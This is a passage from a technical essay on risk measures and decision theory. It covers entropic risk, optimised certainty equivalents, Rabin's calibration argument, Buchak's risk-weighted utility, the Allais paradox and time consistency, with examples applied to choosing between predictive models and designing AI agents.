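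The entropic measure also treats pooling differently. For independent losses, the expectation of $e^{\tau(X+Y)}$ is the product of the expectations of $e^{\tau X}$ and $e^{\tau Y}$, so the entropic risk of the sum is the sum of the risks. Two independent predictors with A's losses have a combined risk of 11.2, and two that always fail together have a combined risk of 15.4. A supervisor using this measure would therefore count no reduction in risk from combining independent losses, and an increase from combining losses that coincide.

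In machine learning the same formula, with the average over training cases in place of the expectation, is the tilted loss. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, showed that its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients for the individual cases, with weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\tau x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau x_j}}.$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, A's loss of 10 gets 90 percent of the weight. If that loss rose to 20, it would get 99.9 percent. CVaR at level 0.8 gives it 50 percent whether it is 10 or 20, because the weight depends only on the loss's rank.

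This sensitivity is harmful when large losses come from corrupted data, and it can make the measure useless for heavy-tailed losses. If a loss exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for every $x \ge 1$, its mean is 2 but its entropic risk is infinite for every $\tau > 0$. Li and colleagues therefore also allow negative $\tau$, which reduces the weight of large losses and is risk-seeking. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees for negative $\tau$ that hold even when the loss has infinite variance. Recent applications include generative models in *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025) and ensembles of language models in *Soft Specialists* (2026).

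Entropic risk also has a worst-case form. For cases with probabilities $p_i$,

$$\text{Ent}_\tau(X) = \max_q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[X] - \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\Big\}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$, and the worst $q$ consists of the weights $w_i$. For A, these weights give an expected loss of 9.125, and subtracting the penalty of 3.516 for departing from the original probabilities gives 5.609. A person who trusts the probabilities and has an exponential curve therefore makes the same choices as a person with a linear curve who doubts the probabilities and penalizes departures from them.

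If the divergence is capped instead of charged for, the measure becomes coherent. With a cap of $\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$ it is the entropic value at risk,

$$\text{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \inf_{\tau > 0} \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\tau X}\big] + \log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big).$$

At level 0.8 it is 8.81 for A, well above the CVaR of 6, and 3 for B, the same as the CVaR.

### Optimised certainty equivalents

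Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle proposed another way to use a curve in 1986. A decision maker sets aside a reserve $c$ and applies the curve only to what the reserve leaves uncovered. The optimised certainty equivalent is the lowest total cost:

$$R_v(X) = \min_c \big\{c + \mathbb{E}[v(X - c)]\big\}.$$

Here $v$ is convex, with $v(0) = 0$ and $v(x) \ge x$. Because the reserve is chosen separately for each loss distribution, adding a constant to the loss raises the best reserve by that constant and leaves the remainder unchanged. The measure is therefore translation equivariant for any such $v$.

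With $v(x) = (e^{\tau x} - 1)/\tau$, setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\tau(X-c)}] = 1$, so the best reserve is the entropic risk. The expected cost of the remainder is then zero, so the total is also the entropic risk. With $v(x) = x + \kappa x^2$, the best reserve is the mean, and the total is the mean plus $\kappa$ times the variance. This measure is not monotone, because $v$ is decreasing for large negative remainders.

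Now let $v$ have two linear pieces, with slope $a$ below zero and slope $b$ above it, where $0 \le a < 1 < b$. Then $v(x) = ax + (b-a)\max(x,0)$, and the total cost is

$$a\,\mathbb{E}[X] + (1-a)\left\{c + \frac{b-a}{1-a}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(X-c,0)]\right\}.$$

 By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the minimum of the expression in braces is CVaR at the level $\alpha$ for which $1/(1-\alpha) = (b-a)/(1-a)$, so

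$$R_v(X) = a\,\mathbb{E}[X] + (1-a)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X).$$

This is the mixture of the mean and CVaR, and the two slopes of $v$ are the two heights of its spectrum. For example, the equal mixture at level 0.8 has slopes of 0.5 and 3. Changing the slope of the loss at a reserve therefore gives the same measure here as weighting losses by rank, provided that the reserve is chosen separately for each model.

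Positive homogeneity requires $v$ to be linear on each side of its bend, so the only coherent optimised certainty equivalents are the mixtures of the mean and one CVaR, with the largest possible loss as the extreme case. Other spectral measures, such as an average of two different CVaRs, are not optimised certainty equivalents.

### Axioms from a coin toss

*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, by Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, characterises the whole family by three axioms. The first, strong risk aversion, is that spreading a loss out around the same mean never lowers its risk. The second, normalisation, is that a sure loss of $c$ has risk $c$. The third, fair-coin compensation, is new.

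Suppose that two institutions must take on losses $X$ and $Y$, one each, and a fair coin decides who gets which. Before the toss they may agree that whoever receives $X$ will pay $a$ to the other. The axiom requires that with the best choice of $a$ the toss adds no risk:

$$\inf_a R(\text{$X + a$ or $Y - a$, by a fair coin}) = \frac{R(X) + R(Y)}{2}.$$

Under CVaR at level 0.8, the risks of A and B average 4.5, but a coin toss between them has a risk of 4.75. If whoever receives A pays 0.5 to whoever receives B, both losses have a quantile of 2.5 at that level, so the same reserve suits both and the risk of the toss falls to 4.5. At level 0.95, the transfer needed is 3.5 in the opposite direction. No single transfer works for both levels, so the average of the CVaRs at these levels violates the axiom. VaR violates it at every level.

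Further conditions pick out particular members of the family:

| Further condition | What remains |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Measures whose $v$ never decreases |
| Monotonicity and positive homogeneity | Mixtures of the mean and one CVaR |
| Monotonicity, and tossing a coin between each of two losses and a common third never changes their ranking | Entropic risk and expected loss |
| Tossing a coin between two losses with equal means never raises the risk above their average | Mean plus a multiple of the variance |

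The condition for entropic risk is a form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Requiring both independence and positive homogeneity leaves only expected loss, which agrees with the proof about certainty equivalents.

Fair-coin compensation is plausible for a regulator of institutions that can trade with each other. An engineer choosing one model has nobody to trade with, so has less reason to accept fair-coin compensation.

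### The risk quadrangle

The reserve formula also connects risk measures to regression. Rockafellar and Uryasev set out the connection in 2013 as the "risk quadrangle", and Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues (2026), in *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization*, extend it. The quadrangle consists of four measures. Regret $V(X)$ is the cost of facing $X$ with no reserve, and risk is the lowest cost with one:

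$$R(X) = \min_c \{c + V(X - c)\}.$$

Error is regret minus the mean, and deviation is risk minus the mean. Deviation is also the smallest error of $X - c$ over all constants $c$. The $c$ that gives this minimum, which Rockafellar and Uryasev call the statistic, also minimises $c$ plus the regret of $X - c$, and the minimum of that sum is the risk.

When $V(X) = \mathbb{E}[v(X)]$, the risk is an optimised certainty equivalent. The values for A are:

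| Risk measure | Regret | Error | Statistic | Risk | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.8 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Equal mixture of mean and CVaR at 0.8 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean plus half the variance | 7.8 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Entropic, $\tau = 0.5$ | 31.0 | 29.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

A regression that minimises the error of its residuals estimates the statistic. For the CVaR quadrangle this is quantile regression.

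Regret need not be an expectation, so the quadrangle covers more than optimised certainty equivalents. Grechuk and colleagues describe a quadrangle in which CVaR is the statistic, so minimising its error estimates CVaR directly. This is consistent with Ziegel's theorem that CVaR has no scoring rule of its own, because the error depends on the whole distribution of residuals and is not an average of penalties on single cases.

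### Rabin's calibration argument

Matthew Rabin argued in 2000 that the curvature of a utility function cannot plausibly explain caution over small stakes. His theorem, in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, shows that if it did, even slight caution over small stakes would imply absurd caution over large ones.

Suppose a person refuses an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110, whatever their wealth. Let $x$ be their total loss so far, with gains counted as negative. Refusing means that

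$$\ell(x + 100) - \ell(x) \ge \ell(x) - \ell(x - 110).$$

Because $\ell$ is convex, the left side is at most $100\,\ell'(x+100)$ and the right side is at least $110\,\ell'(x-110)$. The slope of $\ell$ therefore falls to at most $10/11$ of its value each time the person becomes 210 better off, and rises to at least $11/10$ of its value each time they become 210 worse off.

The benefit of any gain, however large, is then at most

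$$210\,\ell'(x)\left(1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \big(\tfrac{10}{11}\big)^2 + \dots\right) = 210 \times 11\,\ell'(x).$$

The harm of losing $8 \times 210 = 1{,}680$ is at least $210\,\ell'(x)(1 + 1.1 + \dots + 1.1^7)$, or about $210 \times 11.4\,\ell'(x)$. So the person must refuse an even chance of losing 1,680 or gaining any amount, however large.

This derivation comes from Cox and Sadiraj's *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, which also gives the main reply. The axioms of expected utility do not specify what the outcomes are. Rabin assumes they are levels of total wealth, but they could be changes from the person's current wealth. Refusing the small gamble at every level of wealth then establishes only one fact about the utility curve, and the slopes no longer compound. Cox and Sadiraj give a utility curve for changes in wealth under which a person refuses the small gamble but accepts an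 even chance of losing 1,680 or gaining 3,412.

The reply works for many curves but not for the exponential one. Entropic risk is translation equivariant, so anyone who uses it and refuses a gamble from one starting point will refuse it from every other. A person who is just cautious enough to refuse the small gamble would also refuse any gamble with an even chance of losing 763 or more, however large the possible gain. Rabin cites a similar example from Hansson. At $\tau = 0.5$, the value used for A and B, a sure loss of 100 has lower entropic risk than an even chance of losing 101.4 or nothing. An engineer who chooses $\tau$ based on small losses should therefore check what it implies for large ones.

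Positively homogeneous measures avoid this result because the risk they assign to a gamble grows only in proportion to the stakes. A person who uses a distortion measure refuses the small gamble only if $\varphi(\tfrac12)$ is at least $110/210$, or about 0.524. At exactly that value, they accept a 50-50 gamble between losing 1,680 and gaining any amount above 1,848.

However, Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, found that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility. Rank weighting has trouble explaining why people refuse small gambles when they already face a larger, independent uncertainty, such as next year's income. The ranking of the cases then depends almost entirely on income, and the gamble turns out well about as often in the worst cases as in the others. Its weighted value is therefore close to its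 mean, so the person accepts a gamble they would refuse on its own. Only an extreme distortion would explain a refusal. The same problem arises for an engineer who adds a model's losses to a firm's other risks, but not for one who scores the model by its own losses alone.

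## Whether weighting by rank is rational

Suppose a clinician sets the loss for each possible error by asking how much risk she would take to avoid it. She gives the worst error a loss of 10, and gives another a loss of 2 because she finds it as bad as a one-in-five chance of the worst. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, and the losses it produces already include her attitude to risk. If the losses of A and B came from such answers, A would be as bad as a 20 percent chance of the worst error, and B as bad as a 23 percent chance. She should then choose A, and giving extra weight to the loss of 10 would count her caution twice.

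Under expected utility theory, a correct loss function makes a spectrum unnecessary. This is a strong objection to every measure that weights losses by rank, since expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

### Losses chosen for convenience

An engineer can reply that nobody obtains training losses by asking people which gambles they prefer. Squared error is popular because it is easy to differentiate. Classifiers usually learn from cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, because it is smooth and its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The expected utility theorem does not imply that we should minimise the mean of such a loss, because the theorem is about utilities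 derived from preferences between gambles.

The reply is correct, but it counts against CVaR as much as against the mean. Suppose a classifier gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 1 in 100 for one patient and 1 in 10,000 for another. The cross-entropy is 4.6 for the first and 9.2 for the second, but both patients may get the same wrong treatment and suffer the same harm. CVaR would then concentrate on the second patient even though the harm is equal. Someone who distrusts the loss function has a reason to repair it, and once it is repaired, the clinician's objection applies again.

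There is a separate case for rank weighting only if losses measure how bad outcomes are on a scale that was not derived by assuming expected utility and observing choices between gambles. Some caution must also remain once losses are measured this way. Money and days in hospital are such scales, but a defender of the mean can still apply a convex function to them, which gives large losses disproportionate weight. The case for rank weighting then depends on whether such a function can account for all the caution that a reasonable person may have.

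### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak thinks it cannot. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, describes a theory with three components: utilities, the person's own probabilities, and a risk function $r$ that fixes how much the best share $p$ of outcomes matters. For utilities $u_1 \le \dots \le u_n$, with $u_0 = 0$, the risk-weighted expected utility is

$$\text{REU} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r\big(P(\text{utility at least } u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1}).$$

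This is rank-dependent utility with subjective probabilities. For losses, the matching distortion is $\varphi(t) = 1 - r(1-t)$. Buchak's usual example, $r(p) = p^2$, becomes $\varphi(t) = 2t - t^2$. The resulting risk measure is the expected value of the larger of two independent draws of the loss, which is 3.12 for A and 2.51 for B.

She illustrates the theory with someone choosing between a dull, stable job and a start-up. Measured as losses from the best possible outcome, the stable job is a sure loss of 3. The start-up brings a loss of 6 with probability 0.2, 3 with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.29 and 0 with probability 0.01. Its expected loss is 2.99, so it narrowly wins under expected utility. With the distortion it scores

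$$1 \times \varphi(0.99) + 2 \times \varphi(0.7) + 3 \times \varphi(0.2) = 1.00 + 1.82 + 1.08 = 3.90,$$

and the stable job wins easily. The two rules use the same utilities and the same probabilities. They differ only in how much the one-in-five chance of failure counts against the chance of doing well.

Buchak claims that a person may rationally care about how an option's outcomes are spread as well as about the value of each outcome. On her view, anyone reasoning from ends to means must settle how much the worse possibilities should count, and weighting them by probability alone is one permissible way to do so. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers a simple argument for expected utility, which is that a good rule should consider every outcome and weigh each in proportion to its probability. Buchak agrees that a rule should consider every outcome but denies that it must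 weigh them in proportion to their probabilities.

Her theory has to measure utilities without assuming expected utility, so she uses tradeoffs between options that rank the cases in the same order. Suppose a fair coin decides between a small loss on heads and a large one on tails. A person finds losses of 1 and 8 exactly as bad as losses of 2 and 7.5, and losses of 2 and 8 exactly as bad as losses of 3 and 7.5. Reducing the tails loss from 8 to 7.5 offsets raising the heads loss from 1 to 2, and also offsets raising it from 2 to 3, so these two steps are equally bad. Heads always has the smaller loss, so its weight stays the same, and the conclusion holds whatever that weight is. If similar comparisons show that the step from 7.5 to 8 is only half as bad as the step from 1 to 2, the person must be giving tails twice the weight of heads.

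In principle, this answers the charge of double counting. The clinician's numbers contain her attitude to risk because of how she obtained them, and numbers from tradeoffs of this kind would not. In practice, a single choice cannot show whether caution comes from the utility curve or from the rank weighting, and *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) does not try to separate the two in its tests of language models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) places all the caution in the utility curve. It describes training models to treat money and computing power as having steeply diminishing value, and to prefer a sure 40 dollars to an even chance of 100. A rank-weighted agent with $r(p) = p^2$ and linear utility would make the same choice, since it values that gamble at 25 dollars.

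### Allais's choices

Maurice Allais found a pair of choices that no utility curve can explain. Someone draws one of 100 tickets. In the first choice, the safe option pays a million dollars on every ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, five million on tickets 2 to 11, and one million on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under both options. Many people choose the safe option the first time and the risky one the second.

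Let five million be a loss of 0, one million a loss of 1 and nothing a loss of 2. These are the utilities Buchak used, with the sign reversed.

| Choice | Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Expected loss | Loss with $\varphi(t) = 2t - t^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| First | Risky | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.010 |
| Second | Safe | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.89 | 1.988 |
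| Second | Risky | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.980 |

Expected loss favours the risky option by 0.09 in both choices. Other values for the three prizes would change that figure, but it would still be the same in both choices, because tickets 12 to 100 contribute equally to both options within each choice. So no curve for valuing the prizes can make the safe option better in one choice and worse in the other.

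The distortion can favor the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. Moving from safe to risky improves tickets 2 to 11, which lowers the distorted loss by $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0.9) = 0.01$ in either choice. It also worsens ticket 1, which raises the distorted loss by an amount that depends on the ticket's rank. In the first choice, ticket 1 becomes the single worst ticket, and the increase is $\varphi(0.01) = 0.0199$. In the second, 89 other tickets already pay nothing, and the increase is only $\varphi(0.9) - \varphi(0.89) = 0.0021$.

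CVaR at level 0.8 reproduces only half of the pattern. In the first choice it ranks the safe option ahead, with a loss of 1 against 1.05 for the risky option. In the second choice it gives both options a loss of 2, because the worst fifth of tickets pay nothing under either one. Giving some weight to the mean loss as well restores the preference for the risky option in the second choice.

### The sure-thing principle

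Savage uses the table to defend expected utility. If the ticket is between 12 and 100, the two options in each choice pay the same amount, so those tickets give no reason to prefer either option. If it is between 1 and 11, the first choice and the second are identical. The same option should therefore be right in both choices. Savage first chose as most people do, but changed his mind after laying out the tickets this way.

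Buchak answers in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that only outcomes and whole options have fixed values. The value that one part of an option contributes depends on the other parts, because the whole option has features, such as its worst outcome, that no part has alone. The safe option in the first choice guarantees a million, but neither option in the second choice guarantees anything.

Savage's defenders can argue that only one ticket comes up, so good results on tickets that are not drawn do not make a bad result on ticket 1 any worse. Buchak can agree and still hold that a person choosing before the draw may care what the option guarantees. The sure-thing principle is false if it can be rational to care about spread in its own right, and obvious otherwise. The argument from the table therefore assumes most of what it is meant to prove, although Buchak's answer does not establish the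 opposite view either.

Surveys show that the reasoning behind Allais's choices appeals even to people who did not follow it. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, describes a 1968 experiment in which Kenneth MacCrimmon asked subjects to choose, then to pick the more logical of two prepared justifications. About 40 percent made Allais's choices, and 80 percent picked the justification for them. In a second experiment with a more qualitative presentation, the share picking that justification fell to 50 percent. These judgements are weak evidence about rationality because they changed so much with the wording.

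Richard Pettigrew has a different argument for expected utility, based on accuracy. Take two bets on a fair coin, one that loses 100 on heads and one that loses 100 on tails. Each has an expected loss of 50, while the distortion $2t - t^2$ puts each at 75. Whichever way the coin falls, one bet loses 100 and the other loses nothing, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the expected losses and 6,250 for the distorted values. Pettigrew proved that for any set of rank-weighted values, some set of expected values has a smaller total squared error whatever happens.

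Buchak replies that an option's value is meant to rank it against other options, not to forecast its result. A rank-weighter who regards errors about bad results as more serious has no reason to count all squared errors alike. She concedes that her theory cannot describe people as trying to estimate accurately what each option is worth. In practice, CVaR and average loss have separate uses. CVaR may be a good score for choosing between A and B, but anyone budgeting for A's average loss should use 2, not 6.

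Other critics accept that expected utility is too strict but still reject Buchak's alternative. *Rational risk‐aversion (2024)* defends the requirement that someone indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to a coin toss between them. Rank weighting in general violates this requirement, as CVaR does. This violation is harder to excuse than Allais's choices, because few people want to pay to avoid a toss between two things they find equally bad.

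### Redescribing the outcomes

A review of *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak's 2013 book, lists three responses to the Allais paradox: give up expected utility, call the preferences irrational, or describe the outcomes differently. The case for the third is that getting nothing after turning down a sure million feels worse than just getting nothing. If these are different outcomes, they can have different losses, and the proof that no curve works no longer applies. But the disappointment would have to be large. On the scale in the table, the safe option is better only if the disappointed "nothing" has a loss above 11, compared with 2 for the ordinary one.

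Free redescription also threatens to empty the theory. If any outcome may take any loss once someone has described it finely enough, every pattern of choice minimises expected loss and the theory forbids nothing. Pettigrew avoids this with a fixed recipe. He pools all the cases of an option that have the same value, finds how much they contribute to its risk-weighted total, and divides by their probability. For A and B with the distortion $2t - t^2$, the new losses are:

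| Original loss | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Mean of new losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New loss in A | 0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | – | 19.0 | 3.12 |
| New loss in B | – | – | 1.4 | 5.1 | – | 2.51 |

The means equal the rank-weighted values, so the person now counts as minimising an expected loss. Buchak had argued that no such recipe could be consistent, because tied outcomes can be ordered in more than one way, but she concedes that pooling the ties solves this problem.

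Her remaining objection is that the new numbers do not measure anything recognisable. If we measure A's losses relative to its worst case, they become −10, −9, −8 and 0, and no preference changes. The recipe then gives −2, −7.2, −12 and 0, so an original loss of 2 now counts as better than an original loss of 0. If there is any fact about which of A's outcomes the person would rather have, the new numbers cannot be measuring it. She says they muddle two attitudes that are clearer when kept separate.

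For an engineer, the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. Pettigrew's version makes the same preferences rational as Buchak's does, so a person who prefers B for its thinner tail can appeal to either. But under Pettigrew's version a loss of 2 counts as 3.0 in A and 1.4 in B, so an engineer can't write down the new loss without knowing the model's whole distribution. Schwarz, a philosopher who otherwise favours detailed descriptions of outcomes, accepts that for some applications it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods only and revise the decision rule. Training a model looks like one of those applications.

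James Joyce attributes Allais's choices to two irrational habits, overvaluing losses relative to a status quo and letting the wording decide what the status quo is. Buchak agrees that this happens, but not that it is the only reason. She cites a 2003 study by Adam Oliver with health outcomes, in which 14 of 38 people made the analogous choices. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons about the worst cases, two gave reasons of Joyce's kind, and three mixed them. Seven people are too few to settle much. Anyone who prefers B can check whether Joyce's explanation applies to them by redescribing the losses as gains over a loss of 10 and seeing whether they still prefer B.

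### Outcomes that are themselves gambles

The value of a million dollars depends on what it leads to, which is uncertain. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that risk-weighted utility applies to final outcomes, and that it is hard to reconcile the theory with Allais's choices once those outcomes are spelled out. They replaced each prize with a normal distribution around its utility of 0, 1 or 2. At a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form $r(p) = p^x$ gave the usual preferences. At 0.1, exponents between about 2.05 and 2.9 did, but a spread that small makes it practically certain that life is better with the million than without it, which they find implausible. With the added uncertainty, the prize no longer determines the rank of the final outcome, much as with uncertain income in Safra and Segal's argument.

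Buchak first replied that the distributions of outcomes should be skewed. A million dollars protects against disaster without ruling it out, so the outcomes after winning it should have a long tail of bad ones, while the outcomes after winning nothing should have a long tail of good ones. With skewed distributions and a smaller gap between one and five million, she recovers the Allais preferences with $r(p) = p^2$ at standard deviations of up to 0.17. Second, she argues that people in a thought experiment treat the prizes as final, just as they accept the other stipulations. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) find technical and philosophical problems with both replies.

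The difficulty is more pressing for models than for Allais's millions, because most recorded losses stand for a range of later consequences. Suppose A's losses are final, but each loss of 2 for B is the average of a 2 percent chance of a complication costing 100 and a 98 percent chance of no harm. B's expected loss is still 2.3. Its CVaR at level 0.8, however, rises from 3 to

$$\frac{0.014 \times 100 + 0.186 \times 3}{0.2} \approx 9.8,$$

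and A, at 6, is now the safer choice. Anyone who minimises expected loss can replace a chain of consequences by its average without affecting the result. Anyone who weights by rank has to follow the chain to its end.

R. A. Briggs made a related complaint about everyday decisions, using the example of a tub of frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. An expected-utility maximiser can work out one value for the cursed possibilities and one for the others, then combine them. Briggs argued that Buchak's theory removes this shortcut. Buchak showed that it survives when the groups do not overlap in rank. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so a person can assess the two groups separately, as long as their probabilities stay fixed. Grouping by topping fails because outcomes with a topping rank both above and below outcomes without one. Similarly, a hospital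 can summarise its emergency cases by one figure if every loss among them exceeds every routine loss, but it cannot do so for patients grouped by age. Buchak thinks it is appropriate that the theory allows grouping by curse but not by topping, since a sensible buyer would think about the curse first, though the theory still requires more work than expected utility does.

### The long run

A is worse than B for a risk-averse person who uses it once. Over many independent uses the occasional loss of 10 averages out. By the normal approximation, the average loss over $n$ uses, for a predictor with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, has

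$$\text{CVaR}_{0.8} \approx \mu + 1.40\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard deviation is 2.76 for A and 0.46 for B.

| Independent uses | CVaR at 0.8 of A's average loss | CVaR at 0.8 of B's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 2.39 | 2.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| 10,000 | 2.04 | 2.31 |

A overtakes B after roughly 115 uses. Total loss and average loss give the same ranking, because CVaR is positively homogeneous. So a firm that expects to use its predictor a thousand times, and is risk-averse about the total loss, should choose A by its own standard, even if it rejects expected utility.

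Johanna Thoma turned this into a general challenge to Buchak in her 2019 article "Risk Aversion and the Long Run". If rational people judge whole courses of action instead of single choices, and a life contains many risks, maximizing risk-weighted utility leads to roughly the same choices as maximizing expected utility. If they may judge each choice alone, which option is best depends on how they divide their lives into choices, and the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

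For models, the challenge depends on whether the uses are independent. Copies of a model share training data and blind spots, and often meet the same conditions on the same day. If the losses from every two uses have a correlation of 0.01, and the averages stay roughly normal, the CVaR of the average never falls below its value for 100 independent uses. B then stays ahead however many uses are averaged. If every use has the same loss, A's CVaR stays at 6.

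Averaging also requires that the series continue. If a loss of 10 closes the firm, a firm that keeps using A has a 90 percent chance of closing within 22 uses, and fewer than one such firm in 100,000 would reach the 115th. A defender of expected utility can fairly reply that a loss that closes the firm is much worse than five losses of 2, so 10 was the wrong number for it, and with the right number the mean would favour B too. The risk of ruin therefore supports rank weighting only if the recorded loss already includes all the harm from closing.

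An operator who launches one spacecraft with one guidance model cannot count on later launches to make up for a loss of 10. Thoma would reply that the operator takes other risks as well, but these offset the launch only if they are independent of it and comparable in size. Spam filtering is close to the opposite extreme. It involves thousands of small and nearly independent decisions a day, so even a very cautious user has little reason to depart from expected loss.

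### Choosing for other people

So far the person who chooses has also borne the loss, but a developer usually chooses for others, who may be more or less cautious than the developer. Mikaelson and colleagues hold that an AI agent serves its users best when its attitude to risk best fulfils their goals. They also found that recent models tend to be close to risk-neutral, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 5. The sure amount equivalent to an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing was 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1 and about 9.5 for GPT-5.6, and they count the second figure as neutral on their scale. Neutrality may suit a company that makes thousands of small purchases, but it is a poor default for a patient with one operation ahead, unless the patient has asked for it.

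When one decision affects many people, the cases in a loss distribution can represent people instead of possible events. Suppose policies A and B each impose their ten losses on ten people. The economist John Harsanyi proposed judging such policies as if one had an equal chance of being any of the ten. Someone using expected utility in that position would compare only the mean losses and choose A. The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their own place, but he argued that they would protect the position of the worst off. Under his rule, they would choose B, because its largest loss is 3 and A's is 10.

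Spectral measures lie between them. CVaR at level 0.8 is the average loss of the worst-off fifth. The expected value of the worse of two draws equals the mean multiplied by one plus the Gini coefficient, a common index of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same. The coefficient is 0.56 for A and 0.09 for B, which gives 3.12 and 2.51 again. Buchak's 2017 article "Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance" uses this parallel to argue that the interests of the relatively worse off matter more. She adds a principle for taking risks on behalf of others, which is roughly that if we don't know people's attitude to risk, we should assume it is the most cautious reasonable one.

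Fröhlich and Williamson likewise treat the fair distribution of losses among people as mathematically the same problem as caution about uncertain losses, provided that the loss function expresses what matters for fairness. But the reasons for giving extra weight to the worst losses differ. Only one of the possible events will happen, whereas all ten people exist, and the one with the loss of 10 doesn't benefit from the fact that two others lose nothing. A person can therefore reject extra weight for bad events, on Savage's grounds, and still give extra weight to people who are badly off. Harsanyi's conclusion is open to a reversed version of the clinician's objection. If the losses come from people's choices between gambles, they reflect how each person trades risks for themselves, and a further argument is needed to show that they also determine how much one person's loss counts against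 another's.

The long-run argument also changes when the losses fall on people. Suppose a clinic uses A on the same ten patients every week. If the loss of 10 falls on a random patient each time, each patient's average loss approaches 2, and all of them eventually do better under A than under B. If it always falls on the same patient, that patient's average loss stays at 10.

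## Decisions in several steps, and AI agents

An agent that weights losses by rank can change its mind as events unfold, even if its attitude to risk stays the same. This is because a loss's rank depends on what else might happen, and new information rules out some possibilities. An agent that minimizes expected loss does not have such reversals, because the weight it gives a loss does not depend on the loss's rank.

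### An abandoned plan

Suppose an agent judges losses by

$$R(X) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \tfrac12\,\text{CVaR}_{0.5}(X),$$

a spectral measure that gives the worse half of outcomes three times the weight of the better half. A fair coin is about to be tossed. Tails brings a loss of 10. After heads, the agent may take either a sure loss of 4 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 0 and 6.

Before the toss, the plan to gamble has a mean loss of 6.5. In the worst half of cases the loss is 10, so the plan scores $(6.5 + 10)/2 = 8.25$. The plan to take the sure loss has a mean of 7 and scores 8.5, so the agent plans to gamble. After the coin lands heads, the sure loss scores 4 and the gamble, with a mean of 3 and a CVaR of 6, scores 4.5, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the sure loss.

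Before the toss, a loss of 6 belongs to the better half of outcomes, because 10 is worse. Both results of the gamble therefore have the same weight, and the agent in effect compares a mean loss of 3 with a sure loss of 4. After heads, 6 is the worst remaining outcome, and it gets three times the weight of 0.

Let $R_t(X)$ be the risk of $X$ given what the agent knows at time $t$. The measure is time consistent if, for every loss and every $t$,

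$$R_0(X) = R_0\big(R_t(X)\big).$$

Replacing the remaining uncertainty with its later score must not change the present score. In the example, replacing the gamble with 4.5 gives $R_0 = 8.625$ instead of 8.25. Expected loss meets this requirement because an average of conditional averages is the overall average.

### Money pumps and free information

A trader can exploit the reversal. Suppose the agent starts with a contract for the sure loss after heads. Before the toss, it pays 0.1 to exchange this for the gamble, since $8.25 + 0.1$ is less than 8.5. If the coin lands heads, it pays 0.4 to change back, since $4 + 0.4$ is less than 4.5. It loses 4.5 after heads or 10.1 after tails, instead of the 4 or 10 it would have lost by keeping its first contract. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and many regard falling for one as a sign of irrationality.

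The agent also has a reason to avoid information. If it must choose before the toss, it picks the gamble and scores 8.25. If it is offered a look at the coin first, it can foresee that it would take the sure loss after heads, and that plan scores 8.5 when judged before the toss. It would therefore accept an extra loss of up to 0.25 to avoid looking. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent that minimises expected loss never accepts an extra loss to avoid information. With information it can pick the option with the smaller mean in each case, and the average of these smaller means is at most the mean of any option chosen in advance. The same holds for expected utility with any utility curve. Buchak accepts that people who follow her rank-weighted theory will sometimes refuse free evidence.

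### Sophisticated and resolute choice

A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and considers only plans that it will carry out. When offered the first trade, it foresees that accepting would lead to the second and to losses of 4.5 or 10.1, which score 8.7, so it declines and keeps its 8.5. This prevents the money pump, but the agent still cannot reach 8.25 without a way to commit to a plan in advance, and it still refuses to look at the coin.

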